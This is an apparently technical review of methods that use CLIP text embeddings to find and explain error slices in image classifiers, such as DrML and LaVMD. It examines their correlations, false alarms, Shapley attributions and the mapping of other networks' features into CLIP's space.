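A simpler method, ranking the groups by their share of the training images, would have done as well on the first two datasets. On Waterbirds, the order from smallest share to largest is waterbirds on land (1%), landbirds on water (4%), waterbirds on water (22%) and landbirds on land (73%), which matches the order of their accuracies on real images. On FairFace, the shares are 0.3% for Black faces, 0.5% for Asian, 6.4% for Indian and 92.8% for White, which again matches the order on real images and avoids the reversal in the text ranking. Zhang and colleagues don't make this comparison.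 Counting requires someone to label the attributes of the training images, and it doesn't predict how low the accuracy of a rare group will be. But its success means that the order of the groups on Waterbirds and FairFace is not strong evidence for the text method.

Counting training images doesn't work on dSpritesV, because ten of the twelve combinations of colour and shape have none and therefore tie. Ranking the combinations with sentences puts green triangles and orange squares at the bottom, and the classifier does fail on both. This is the best evidence that text gives a tester information that a list of training images couldn't.

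### The false alarm about pink triangles

The same dataset contains DrML's largest errors. For pink triangles, the text-based estimate was 50.4%, barely better than guessing between the two shapes, but the head classified 98.6% of the images correctly. The estimate for red triangles was off by almost as much.

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless count pink triangles as a correct discovery, because the training set contained none. But a head that recognises the shape can classify it correctly in an unfamiliar colour. Pink triangles also don't meet the paper's definition of an error slice. Their error rate is 1.4%, while the overall rate is at least 18%, because green triangles and orange squares each make up nearly a tenth of the validation images and the head gets almost all of them wrong. The claim that the method "accurately predicts the slice performances on images" therefore holds for Waterbirds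 and, within a few points, for FairFace, but not for dSpritesV.

The cause of the error is uncertain. If the text figures are average probabilities, the head may have correctly classified most of the pink sentences as "triangle" by a small margin, and its accuracy would look less alarming. Even so, a head that is nearly always right on the images should be more confident on the sentences. The word "triangle" may move a text embedding less in the direction the head uses for shape than a drawn triangle moves an image embedding, in which case colour would have too much influence on the text result. Alternatively, something in the pair-specific remainder may shift all the sentences towards "square". That would also explain why the text figure for orange squares is too high, but it would make the figure for green triangles too low, and that figure is also too high. Results for pink and red squares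 would help to distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

LaVMD also produced false alarms. For the attributes with the largest and smallest error gaps, Jiang and colleagues looked up the class's test images that CLIP scored as closest to each word. As expected, the classifier was less accurate on the landbird images closest to "water", "landscape" and "sky", attributes whose predicted gaps were all 12 or 13 points. But other attributes with large predicted gaps did not correspond to low accuracy on images. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because some words are ambiguous and the adapter had not captured all the visual features.

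Some of the sentences may also have been mislabeled. For the NICO++ class "waterways", the attribute with the largest gap was "beak", at 54 points. Birds are another class in that dataset, so a classifier that assigns "a photo of beak and waterways" to birds is arguably correct. A tester can avoid this by removing any attribute that names or strongly implies a different class.

A false alarm wastes some of the developer's effort on collecting pictures of pink triangles, only to find nothing wrong. It does more damage if the developer skips that check and reports the failure or retrains the head to fix it. The published table can't show how common false alarms are, because it covers only four of the twelve combinations in dSpritesV and four of the seven races in FairFace.

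### How far the correlations can be trusted

A better summary would cover all the slices, and Zhang and colleagues provide one in the form of correlations. These are the Spearman correlations between the results on each slice's test inputs and the head's performance on the slice's real images:

| Test inputs for each slice | Waterbirds | FairFace | dSpritesV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw text, right or wrong | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
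| One raw text, probability | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| One reworded text, probability | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Reworded text in 80 templates, probability | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| One generated image, probability | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Twenty generated images, probability | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The full method with 80 templates had Pearson correlations of 0.68 on Waterbirds, 0.72 on FairFace and 0.79 on dSpritesV. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line.

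If the predicted and real scores both followed bell curves, a Pearson correlation of 0.68 would mean that roughly 45% of the slices in the predicted worst tenth were also in the real worst tenth. At a correlation of 0.79, the share would be about 55%, while picking slices at random would give 10%. The ranking is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist of slices to check with images, but much less useful for declaring the other slices safe, because the shortlist would miss about half of the worst ones.

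The Waterbirds figure needs more care, because the images are spread very thinly. If each slice is one species in one place, about 1,200 images cover 800 slices. Most slices then have one or two images or none at all, and the measured accuracy of a slice is usually 0%, 50% or 100%. Consider a forecast that uses only the four group accuracies and gives the same figure to every species in a group. Differences between the groups contribute a variance of about 0.051 to the image results. The variance of single images within the groups is about 0.118. With $n$ images per slice, the forecast would have a correlation with the results of

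$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051}{0.051 + 0.118/n}},$$

which is 0.55 for one image and 0.68 for two.

The published correlation of 0.68 could therefore come entirely from differences between the four groups. This is encouraging for broad slices, since noise in the images may be keeping the correlation down. But it doesn't support drawing conclusions from the ranking of species. If the sentences for one kind of grebe in a bamboo forest rank last out of 800, the experiment gives no reason to think this grebe is harder to classify than other waterbirds in forests.

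On FairFace, the correlation may largely reflect attributes other than race. The 126 slices combine race, age and gender, and the head's accuracy differs by only six points between the four reported races. Age could easily matter more, because an infant's gender is hard to tell from a photograph, and a head trained on a balanced set of faces would have the same difficulty. The correlation across the 126 slices could therefore be high even if the predicted ranking of races, which the experiment was designed to reveal, is poor. Zhang and colleagues don't break the correlation down by attribute.

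dSpritesV has about 240 images per slice, so noise isn't a concern, but the correlation doesn't show how large the errors are. It ignores any overall shift or stretching of the scores. The Pearson correlation across the four dSpritesV slices in the earlier table is 0.94, even though two of the predictions are wrong by more than 40 points. The method's users should therefore rank the slices with text but measure accuracy with images.

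### Sensitivity to wording

Replacing the bare list of words with a caption-like sentence on FairFace produced the largest increase in the table of correlations. With the same head, faces and attributes, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.57 and the Pearson correlation from 0.18 to 0.70. In the bell-curve calculation, the share of correct picks in the worst tenth rises from 16% (close to random) to 47%.

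The effect was smaller on Waterbirds. On dSpritesV, where only the commas changed, the Spearman correlation fell by 0.01. It's hard to predict which dataset will be sensitive.

Without images, a tester couldn't measure which of the two rankings of the FairFace slices is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had reason to prefer the caption-like wording in advance, because CLIP's developers had already recommended such prompts. But that advice doesn't settle smaller choices, such as whether to call a 65-year-old "elderly" or "senior". A tester can partly address this by ranking the slices with several reasonable wordings. If the rankings disagree, at least one is wrong, though rankings that agree may still share an error.

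Wording also affects how DrML compares with other methods. With the raw text, its correlation on FairFace was lower than that of a single generated image.

### Generated images and Domino as baselines

An alternative to embedding sentences is to generate images of each slice from its description with a text-to-image model and run the classifier head on them, which avoids the modality gap. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a leading generator of 2022, using twenty images per slice, and it did worse than text on all three datasets. They call the margin large, which is fair for dSpritesV (0.46 against 0.70) but overstated for Waterbirds (0.60 against 0.65). They also estimate that generating images takes thousands of times as much computation as DrML.

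Many of the drawings were wrong. One bird had lobster claws instead of a head, one woman had arms growing out of her chest, and some portraits contained two people or no face. A head's mistakes on such pictures are weak evidence of how it handles photographs, so the baseline's results depended as much on the generator of the time as on the idea.

Generators have improved since then, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer one. They still don't always draw what the prompt asks for. *FineGRAIN* (2025) collected human judgements of pictures from five newer generators. On prompts that at least one generator got right and at least one got wrong, VQAScore, an automatic measure of whether a picture matches its prompt, agreed with people only 57.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 84% on whether objects had the right colours. A tester who generates images would therefore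 still have to look at many of them, but a faithful picture of a gull in a forest could well be a better test input than a sentence about one.

Zhang and colleagues' other baseline was Domino, which missed most of the planted failures when its images didn't include them. Its descriptions were poor even when the failing images were available. It described one Waterbirds cluster with "coast guards" and another with "mammoths", though neither appears in the photographs. On FairFace, with a more balanced set of images, it found some of the right groups, but the descriptions didn't mention race.

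Jiang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this test. They removed waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the Waterbirds validation set in stages and measured precision at 10. Random choice would score 0.5.

| Share of failing groups in the validation set | Domino | LaVMD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (original) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.95 |

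LaVMD's score stays constant because the method doesn't use these labelled images. Domino is slightly better when the failing groups are common and falls behind only when they are absent. Each score is based on only 20 images, ten for each of two classes, so the difference between 1.00 and 0.95 is one image, and Domino's fall to 0.75 is four more. The test suggests that a small number of failing images is enough for Domino, at least on a dataset with one strong and simple bias. If so, text has an advantage only for contexts that are entirely or almost entirely missing from the collection.

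### Newer encoders

DrML's published slice correlations all come from CLIP ViT-B/32, an encoder from 2021. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated them on an encoder from 2025 or 2026. A newer encoder might give better predictions, but there is no strong reason to assume so, because the modality gap persists. Dhimoïla and colleagues also found it in SigLIP2, a more recent model trained on a mixture of objectives.

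In the closest recent experiment, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested transfer between photographs and printed words. *Reading Between the Layers* used photographs of 143 kinds of object and pictures of the class names in various fonts and sizes. The researchers trained a linear classifier on one kind of picture and tested it on the other, using the features from each layer of an image encoder. In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, transfer rose noticeably only in the last tenth of the layers. In two encoders of similar size trained without captions, it stayed near chance at every layer, although both could classify the photographs and the printed words separately.

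This supports the view that training on captions is what makes heads transferable, at least at that size, since a much larger encoder without caption training did show some transfer. The result doesn't test DrML, because a single image encoder processed both kinds of picture and the words were class names rather than contexts. Karki and colleagues also found that CLIP matched printed descriptions of number and size to pictures better than it matched descriptions of direction, such as an apple to the right of a banana. If text encoders have the same weakness, position would be a poor attribute to vary in probe texts.

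*Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) relies on the transfer that Zhang and colleagues reported. It trains a head on CLIP image embeddings, then continues training it on embeddings of text generated by a language model. The training is meant to make the classifier more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a slice that scores badly in text also scores badly in images.

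Other recent work, like Domino, starts from existing images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average embedding of each class from its images, so that they cluster by surroundings rather than by main object. It then gives a collage of each cluster to a vision-language model, which describes it in five words. This could fix Domino's odd descriptions, since the model works from the images instead of choosing from a list of phrases. *CB-SLICE* (2026) looks for slices in classifiers that use named concepts to make decisions, which ties the explanation of a failure more closely to the decision.

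*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) relies more on text to find failures of medical image classifiers. Clustering the written reports that accompany the images found the failing groups about as well as clustering the images, with less computation. But each report describes an image that a hospital has already taken, so the method can't predict how a classifier would perform on a kind of patient missing from the records.

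## Measuring which attributes sway the prediction

A low score for waterbirds in bamboo forests doesn't show whether the forest or the birds caused it. To find out, a tester can change one attribute and keep the rest of the sentence. For example, Zhang and colleagues compare "A photo of *species* on the ocean" with "A photo of *species*". The tester runs the head on both sentences for each species, subtracts the second waterbird probability from the first, and averages the differences. This is a counterfactual test, because it compares a prediction with the one the head would have made without the ocean. The same test with photographs would require a large collection with labelled attributes, or pairs of pictures that differ only in the background.

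### Dividing the effect between attributes

The effect of an attribute depends on what else is in the sentence. Suppose a head gives these probabilities for waterbird:

| Attributes in the sentence | Probability of waterbird |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Ocean | 0.80 |
| Gull | 0.90 |
| Gull and ocean | 0.98 |

Mentioning the ocean raises the probability by 0.30 when the sentence doesn't name a species, but by only 0.08 when it mentions a gull. Measuring each attribute on its own would give effects that add up to 0.70, although adding both raises the probability by only 0.48. Measuring each with the other already present would give effects that add up to 0.26.

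Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The influence of attribute $a$ on class $c$ is

$$s_c(a) = \sum_{F \subseteq A \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|F|!\,(|A| - |F| - 1)!}{|A|!}\,\bigl(p_c(F \cup \{a\}) - p_c(F)\bigr).$$

Here $A$ is the set of all attributes, $F$ is any subset of $A$ that leaves out $a$, and $p_c(F)$ is the average probability of class $c$ on sentences with the attributes in $F$. If the attributes are added to the sentence one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the attributes in $F$ come before $a$.

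Two attributes can be added in two orders, and an attribute's influence is the average of what it adds in each. The ocean adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its influence is 0.19. The gull adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.18 if it comes second, so its influence is 0.29. These influences add up to 0.48, the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.98, and averaging keeps them from depending on an arbitrary choice of order.

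### Attributes that exclude each other

The formula assumes that attributes can appear in any combination, but each Waterbirds picture has only one species and one background. Waterbirds has 204 attributes if every species and every place counts separately, and the formula gives each size of subset the same total weight, 1/204. For the ocean, the only subsets that make sense are the empty one and the 200 that contain a single species, which together have about 1% of the weight. The other 99% would go to contradictory descriptions, such as a bird that is both a gull and a pelican, in a forest and on the ocean.

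Neither the paper nor the code's README explains how Zhang and colleagues dealt with this. Each of their sentences names one place, so they can't have applied the formula literally to all the subsets.

The same problem arises in tabular data when a model has a separate yes-or-no column for each value of a category. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) points out that splitting a category this way changes the number of players in the game, and treats the columns as one coalition instead. Adding up the columns' Shapley values doesn't generally give the same answer. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the belief that it does a "common misconception" and recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

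A simpler solution for probe texts is to treat "place" as a single attribute with "ocean" as one of its values. Waterbirds then has two attributes, species and place, and every subset corresponds to a sensible sentence.

The tester still has to choose a baseline. A sentence that names no place may not be neutral, because every photograph of a gull has some background and the text encoder may have learned to associate gulls with the sea. Snorkel AI's *Data development* reports that models like CLIP sometimes responded more to descriptions of a bird's habitat than to descriptions of its appearance. Comparing "on the ocean" with "in the forest" is therefore safer than comparing it with no place, and it also keeps the two sentences similar in length and form.

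### Logits and probabilities

Influence can also be measured in logits, the scores that a head converts to probabilities. For a linear head with two classes, the logit is $s(y) = w \cdot y + b$, where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights, and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$.

Let $y_1$ and $y_0$ be the embeddings of the sentences with and without the ocean, and let $x_1$ and $x_0$ be the embeddings of matching images. If the modality gap is a constant $g$, then $y_1 = x_1 - g$ and $y_0 = x_0 - g$, so

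$$s(y_1) - s(y_0) = w \cdot (x_1 - g) - w \cdot (x_0 - g) = s(x_1) - s(x_0).$$

The gap cancels, so the sentences give the same change in logit as the images. This works without mean centring, regardless of the head's weight along $g$.

The gap can distort an attribute's measured effect if we compare probabilities instead of logits. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a change of 23 points. If the gap shifts both logits up by 3, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.98, a change of 3 points, even though the head responds to the ocean exactly as before.

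The gull example changes in the same way if the gap lowers all four logits by 2:

| Influence | Ocean | Gull |
|---|---|---|
| In probability, no shift | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| In probability, logits lowered by 2 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| In logits, with or without the shift | 1.54 | 2.35 |

In the original example, the ocean's effect also rises from 1.39 to 1.69 in logits when the sentence mentions a gull. Its effect on the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.08, but only because the probability is already close to 1 and can't rise much further. The fall therefore doesn't show that the head relies less on the background when the bird is mentioned.

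The choice of scale can change which attribute ranks first. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a model whose most important features rank differently in log-odds (the logit of a two-class model) and in probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) also finds such disagreements, and argues for using probability when a model is meant to estimate one, such as the risk that a borrower will default. There is a case for using probability in image classification too, since a rise from 0.95 to 0.98 will rarely change the predicted class. But text embeddings are least reliable for estimating the overall level of the logits, and effects on probability depend on that level. Testers should therefore report changes in logits when they use sentences, and use images to measure effects on probability or accuracy.

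They should also calculate the change for each pair of sentences before averaging. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the log-odds of an average probability can differ from the average log-odds. In its example, the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. Their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. With more than two classes, the equivalent measure is the change in the difference between two classes' logits.

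Using logits doesn't remove the pair-specific remainder, the part of the gap that varies between pairs. Two sentences that differ by one phrase probably share much of their remainder, and the shared part cancels, but the part due to the phrase itself remains. If the text encoder slightly misplaces "on the ocean", the error recurs in the sentences for all 200 species, so averaging over species won't remove it. Trying "at sea" and "over open water" as well would give some idea of how large the error is. The cancellation also fails for a multi-layer perceptron, because a constant shift in its input can change how strongly it responds to the ocean.

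### DrML's attribute results

Zhang and colleagues report influences in probability:

| Waterbirds: effect on "waterbird" | | dSpritesV: effect on "triangle" | | FairFace: effect on "female" | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | +0.31 | Orange | +0.37 | Very old | +0.02 |
| Natural lake | +0.07 | Red | −0.05 | Young | +0.02 |
| Broadleaf forest | −0.15 | Pink | −0.12 | Little | −0.01 |
| Bamboo forest | −0.19 | Green | −0.33 | Infant | −0.02 |

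They computed the first figure from sentences and didn't measure influence on images. But they interpret it as meaning that the waterbird probability rises by 0.3 on average when the ocean is present "in a bird image".

Their slice accuracies allow a rough check. In the table, the two kinds of water raise the waterbird probability by 0.19 on average and the two kinds of forest lower it by 0.17, a difference of 0.36. On the real validation images, 22% of which show waterbirds, the head predicted "waterbird" 41 percentage points more often on water than on land. The sentences therefore give a good estimate of how much the head relies on backgrounds.

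The same weighting of the text results for the four slices also gives 0.36, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues calculated influence from ordinary sentences that each name one place. The influences add up to 0.03. They would add up to zero if the baseline were the average of the four places, so Zhang and colleagues apparently used a different baseline.

The baseline matters more on dSpritesV. The table lists the two highest and two lowest influences, and red is second highest at −0.05, so five of the six colours must lower the probability of "triangle". That is possible if the baseline is a sentence without a colour, but then part of each effect comes from naming any colour. Compared with the average colour, pink's influence would be −0.06 to −0.08 instead of −0.12.

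Zhang and colleagues find the pink result particularly interesting because the training set contained no pink shapes. Yet the head classified nearly all images of pink triangles correctly. This is consistent with the pink result if pink moves the logit towards "square" by too little to change the answer. For orange and green, the head's errors on images confirm the direction of the effect.

The influences also allow an estimate for pink squares, which the paper doesn't report. If each influence is an average over triangles and squares, the text results for pink, green and orange together imply that the head gave "triangle" a probability between 0.09 and 0.21 on sentences about pink squares. So the head leans towards "square" on these sentences, and the word for the shape also has a fairly weak effect. The two problems together could cause the false alarm about pink triangles.

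On FairFace, no listed influence exceeds 0.03, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head learned no obvious spurious correlation. Yet they also report in their ethics statement that race affected the prediction of gender. Both claims can be true because influence on "female" is averaged over women and men. Suppose the head gives "female" a probability of 0.96 for White women and 0.04 for White men, but 0.90 for Black women and 0.10 for Black men. The average is 0.50 for both races, so race has no influence by this measure, even though the predictions are less certain for both Black women and Black men. Calculating influence separately for women and men would reveal this difference.

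### The classifier or the text encoder

For a linear head, the change in logit is $w \cdot (y_1 - y_0)$. The weights $w$ are learned from images, while the difference $y_1 - y_0$ comes entirely from the text encoder. A large influence could therefore mean that the head relies on the ocean, or that the encoder's embeddings of "ocean" and "waterbird" partly share a direction.

The results for the ocean (+0.31) and the natural lake (+0.07) illustrate the problem. Both served as water backgrounds in training. The head may really respond less to lakes, perhaps because lake photographs include trees and shores and so look more like land. Or the text encoder may represent "natural lake" poorly. Splitting the image results by type of water would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them that way.

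Some evidence suggests that differences between text embeddings capture the intended attribute. *DOS* (2025), a paper on image generation, subtracts a text embedding for "desert" from one for "Arctic" and adds the result to the embedding of "A camel". The generator replaced the desert background with an arctic scene and kept the camel. But this generator takes text embeddings as input, so the example doesn't show that a head trained on image embeddings would respond to the same direction. Mistretta and colleagues' objection to comparing texts with each other also applies to differences between texts.

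Text embeddings can also mix attributes. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, warn that a vision-language model may give "baldness" and "male" similar vectors. If adding "bald" to a sentence made a gender classifier more confident of "male", the tester couldn't tell whether the classifier had learned to use baldness or the embedding of "bald" also encoded maleness. Tokas and colleagues reduce the overlap by subtracting the average text embedding and making the concept vectors perpendicular, although they found that these steps can add noise with some models. They use the vectors to find images that show a concept, locate the part of each image that contains it, and choose the best way to hide that part, such as blurring it. They then measure the concept's effect by how much hiding the part changes the classifier's output.

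Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, read influence from the weights of a linear head, but also tested some of the results on pictures. Their method, BEE, starts each class's weights $w_k$ at the text embedding of the class name and trains them on images. It then takes phrases from captions of the training images, removes those related to any class, and scores each remaining phrase with embedding $t$ by

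$$w_k \cdot t - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot t.$$

This is the difference between two classes' logits (without constants), so a constant gap doesn't change how the phrases rank as long as the comparison class $k'$ stays the same.

One of the phrases BEE found for the ImageNet class "fire truck" was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in 100% of the first set but 5.3% of the second, and it classified 93.4% of the second set as "fire truck". This is strong evidence that a bias found with text can affect how a model classifies images. However, it is one of a few selected examples, and adding firemen may also make the bird smaller or less central.

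The score still mixes the two explanations. "Firemen" and "fire truck" are related, so their text embeddings were probably similar before any training on ImageNet. Since the weights started at the class name's embedding, part of the final score may come from that initial similarity. Subtracting the phrase's initial score would isolate what training added. A tester could do the same with DrML by comparing the head with one trained on pictures with balanced backgrounds. The text difference $y_1 - y_0$ is the same for both heads, so if the ocean has much less influence on the balanced head, the first head must have learned the extra influence from its training images.

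## Diagnosing classifiers that were not built on CLIP

Most image classifiers have no text encoder, so a tester can't give them the embedding of a sentence. In ResNet18, a typical small image network, the feature extractor turns a picture into a vector of 512 numbers, and the last layer turns that vector into class scores. Many CLIP embeddings also have 512 numbers, but CLIP and ResNet18 learned their coordinates separately, so a text embedding fed straight into ResNet18's last layer would produce meaningless scores.

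The remedy is to learn a map between the two spaces. Running the same picture through both networks gives a pair of vectors, and a map fitted to many such pairs can predict one vector from the other. The pictures don't need labels. Three designs use this idea:

| Design | Direction of the map | Type of map | Role of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-concept | Classifier to CLIP | Linear | A direction to compare pictures with |
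| Concept-based analysis | Classifier to CLIP | Linear | Part of a condition that a program checks |
| LaVMD | CLIP to classifier | Non-linear | An input to the classifier's last layer |

Only LaVMD predicts what the classifier would output for a sentence. The other two designs keep the text in CLIP's space and map the classifier's features into that space.

### Comparing the classifier's features with text

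Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fit a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $d$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\lVert M f(x) + d - v(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector for picture $x$ and $v(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of the same picture. They then compare $Mf(x) + d$ with a text embedding $t$ by cosine similarity. Because the map is linear,

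$$t \cdot (Mf(x) + d) = (M^\top t) \cdot f(x) + t \cdot d,$$

so $M^\top t$ is a direction in the classifier's own feature space that represents the text. Earlier methods needed a set of example pictures to find such a direction.

The team tested the map with zero-shot classification. The networks had about 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet, which is roughly 0.3% the size of CLIP's training set. On a task with 17 broad classes, networks trained without any labels reached 85% accuracy. Most networks were barely better than chance at reading digits. Most also beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had eleven plain swatches, so each swatch counted for nine percentage points. Colours were the least reliable attributes on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled attributes.

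These results show that the features contain information about a concept, but not that the classifier's last layer uses it. For example, a network's features may clearly encode the background even if the background has no effect on the predicted class.

Moayeri and colleagues also used the map to diagnose a shift in the data. ObjectNet is a set of photographs taken in people's homes, and ImageNet classifiers perform poorly on it. The team measured how similar each picture's mapped features were to the text "indoors", and found significantly higher similarities for ObjectNet than for ImageNet. Such a difference can suggest why a classifier is failing, but it doesn't establish the cause. The researchers also already knew where the photographs came from, whereas someone monitoring a classifier would have to track many concepts and then check which shifts affect accuracy.

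Another use of the map comes closer to testing the classifier itself. The classifier's last layer has a weight vector for each class. Moayeri and colleagues mapped these vectors into CLIP's space and had a language model turn each one into a word. For one network, the weights for "water tower" produced "freeway". In a study of three networks, human judges found that about 11% of the words described something common in the class's pictures other than the main object. Such words may point to spurious correlations. The judgements are rough, though, because two judges choosing among four answers agreed only 54% of the time.

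The loss used to train the map affects which information the map keeps. When the team trained it to classify ImageNet pictures instead of to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, zero-shot accuracy rose by about 5% on tasks related to ImageNet but fell by about 11% on others. A map trained on classes can discard everything that doesn't distinguish them, which makes it poorly suited to diagnosis, where the background often matters.

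### Turning sentences into conditions a program can check

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of map for formal verification, which tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some region instead of testing examples. The properties are built from predicates such as "wheels > ears". This one holds for a picture if its mapped features have a higher cosine similarity with the text for "wheels" than with the text for "ears". One specification is

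$$\text{predict(truck)} \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

Whenever the classifier predicts "truck", its features must match wheels better than ears. If they don't, that would suggest the classifier chose "truck" for the wrong reason.

The condition is easy to check because it is linear. Let $z$ be the classifier's feature vector, and let $q_w$ and $q_e$ be the two text embeddings scaled to length one. Both cosines have the length of $Mz + d$ in the denominator, so it cancels, leaving

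$$(Mz + d)\cdot(q_w - q_e) > 0.$$

If the last layer is linear, "the classifier predicts truck" is also a set of linear inequalities in $z$. A solver searches the chosen region for a $z$ that satisfies them but breaks the condition on wheels and ears. If none exists, the specification holds in that region. Mangal and colleagues prove that checking the last layer on the feature vectors of a set of pictures is equivalent to checking the whole network on those pictures, so the solver doesn't need to process pixels. Each check took at most a few seconds.

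A constant modality gap mostly cancels in $q_w - q_e$, as it does in differences in logits, but the parts of the gap that differ between the two texts remain.

The team tried this on a ResNet18 with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL10's ten classes. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the class's training images. Trucks had six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, and pairing them gave 72 predicates. For verification, the team kept only the predicates that held on over 95% of training images.

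The proofs cover very little because the properties hold only in small regions. Nobody knows how to describe the set of all feature vectors that real pictures produce, so the team used boxes, with a minimum and a maximum for each of the 512 features. All the specifications held at once in three of 21 small boxes. Each of those three contained a single valid input, so the proof established no more than running the classifier on that input would. When the team treated CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample in every case.

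These counterexamples may not be faults in the classifiers, because the solver may return a vector that no photograph could produce. If two features always rise together in real pictures, a box still includes vectors in which one is high and the other low. Mangal and colleagues say that violations often came from such noise in the region.

### When the classifier and CLIP disagree about a picture

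In one example, the ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. Mapping the ResNet's features into CLIP's space and applying CLIP's zero-shot classifier also gave "ship". Mangal and colleagues count this as evidence that the spaces are not faithfully aligned, because a faithful map would reproduce CLIP's embedding of the plane. But diagnosis needs a map that preserves the classifier's mistakes. If the mapped features always matched CLIP's embeddings, they would not show where the feature extractor goes wrong.

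*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses this. The method takes a picture that the classifier gets wrong and CLIP gets right, and applies CLIP's zero-shot classifier to the mapped features. If the result is wrong, the method attributes the mistake to the feature extractor. If it is right, the features contained enough information, and the method attributes the mistake to the last layer. On a ResNet18 trained on RIVAL10, about 40% of ordinary mistakes came from the extractor and 60% from the last layer. For adversarial inputs, which are pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool the network, 90% came from the extractor.

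The split depends on the map's accuracy, because an inaccurate map can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The method would count such errors as faults of the extractor, so 40% may be too high. Mangal and colleagues' map explained 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of test pictures, so it could have caused a fair number of these errors.

Hu and colleagues also look for the concepts behind the mistakes. For each pair of concepts, they compare how often the predicate holds for misclassified and correctly classified pictures of a class. A large difference suggests which concepts to look for when collecting more training pictures.

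*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a map in the same direction to find error slices. For each class, it subtracts the average mapped features of the misclassified pictures from those of the correctly classified ones, and retrieves the sentences closest to the difference. For landbirds, these were mostly about birds in bamboo forests. A language model uses the sentences to suggest attributes the classifier may depend on, and LADDER then measures the error rate on pictures that lack each attribute. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on more than 200 classifiers and report better slice discovery than Domino and similar methods, especially on medical images. But like Domino, LADDER needs labelled pictures of a failure to find it.

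### Feeding sentences to the classifier's last layer

Jiang and colleagues reverse the map so that a sentence can reach the classifier. LaVMD works as follows:

1. Run unlabelled pictures through CLIP's image encoder $h_v$ and the classifier's feature extractor $f$, and centre the CLIP embeddings.
2. Train an adapter $T$, a small multi-layer perceptron with one or two hidden layers, to predict the classifier's features from CLIP's embeddings. The loss is

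$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \bigl| f(x) - T(h_v(x)) \bigr|.$$

3. Replace the image encoder with CLIP's text encoder $h_T$ and keep the classifier's last layer $\phi$. The result, $\phi(T(h_T(\cdot)))$, is a proxy that takes a sentence and returns one of the classifier's classes.
4. Calculate the error gap for each class $y$ and attribute $a$:

$$\Delta(y, a) = e(y, a) - e(y).$$

The proxy's error rate is $e(y,a)$ on sentences with the attribute and $e(y)$ on sentences without it.

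5. Rank the attributes of each class by error gap and keep the highest.

For example, if the proxy misclassifies 60 of 80 sentences about landbirds and water but only 12 of 80 about landbirds in general, the error gap for water is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. The error gap is useless if the proxy misclassifies every sentence about landbirds in general, because $e(y)$ is then 1 and no attribute can have a positive gap.

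The team fine-tuned ResNet18 networks on three biased datasets. On Waterbirds, the classifier averaged 81.4% accuracy but only 40.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 95.7% and 35.6%. On NICO++, it scored 86.7% on pictures with the usual context for their class and 75.1% on the others.

The table compares how well several methods recovered the failing groups, using precision at 10:

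| Method | Labelled pictures needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure directions (Jain and colleagues) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Domino | Yes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| LaVMD | No | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

FACTS, a 2023 method by Yenamandra and colleagues, exaggerates a classifier's bias through extra training and then clusters its pictures. LaVMD scores nearly as high without labelled pictures, but the comparison isn't strict because Jiang and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the FACTS paper, which used a ResNet50. The score also measures how well a method names the right context rather than how well it predicts accuracy, and the adapter affects the score only by determining which attributes are listed.

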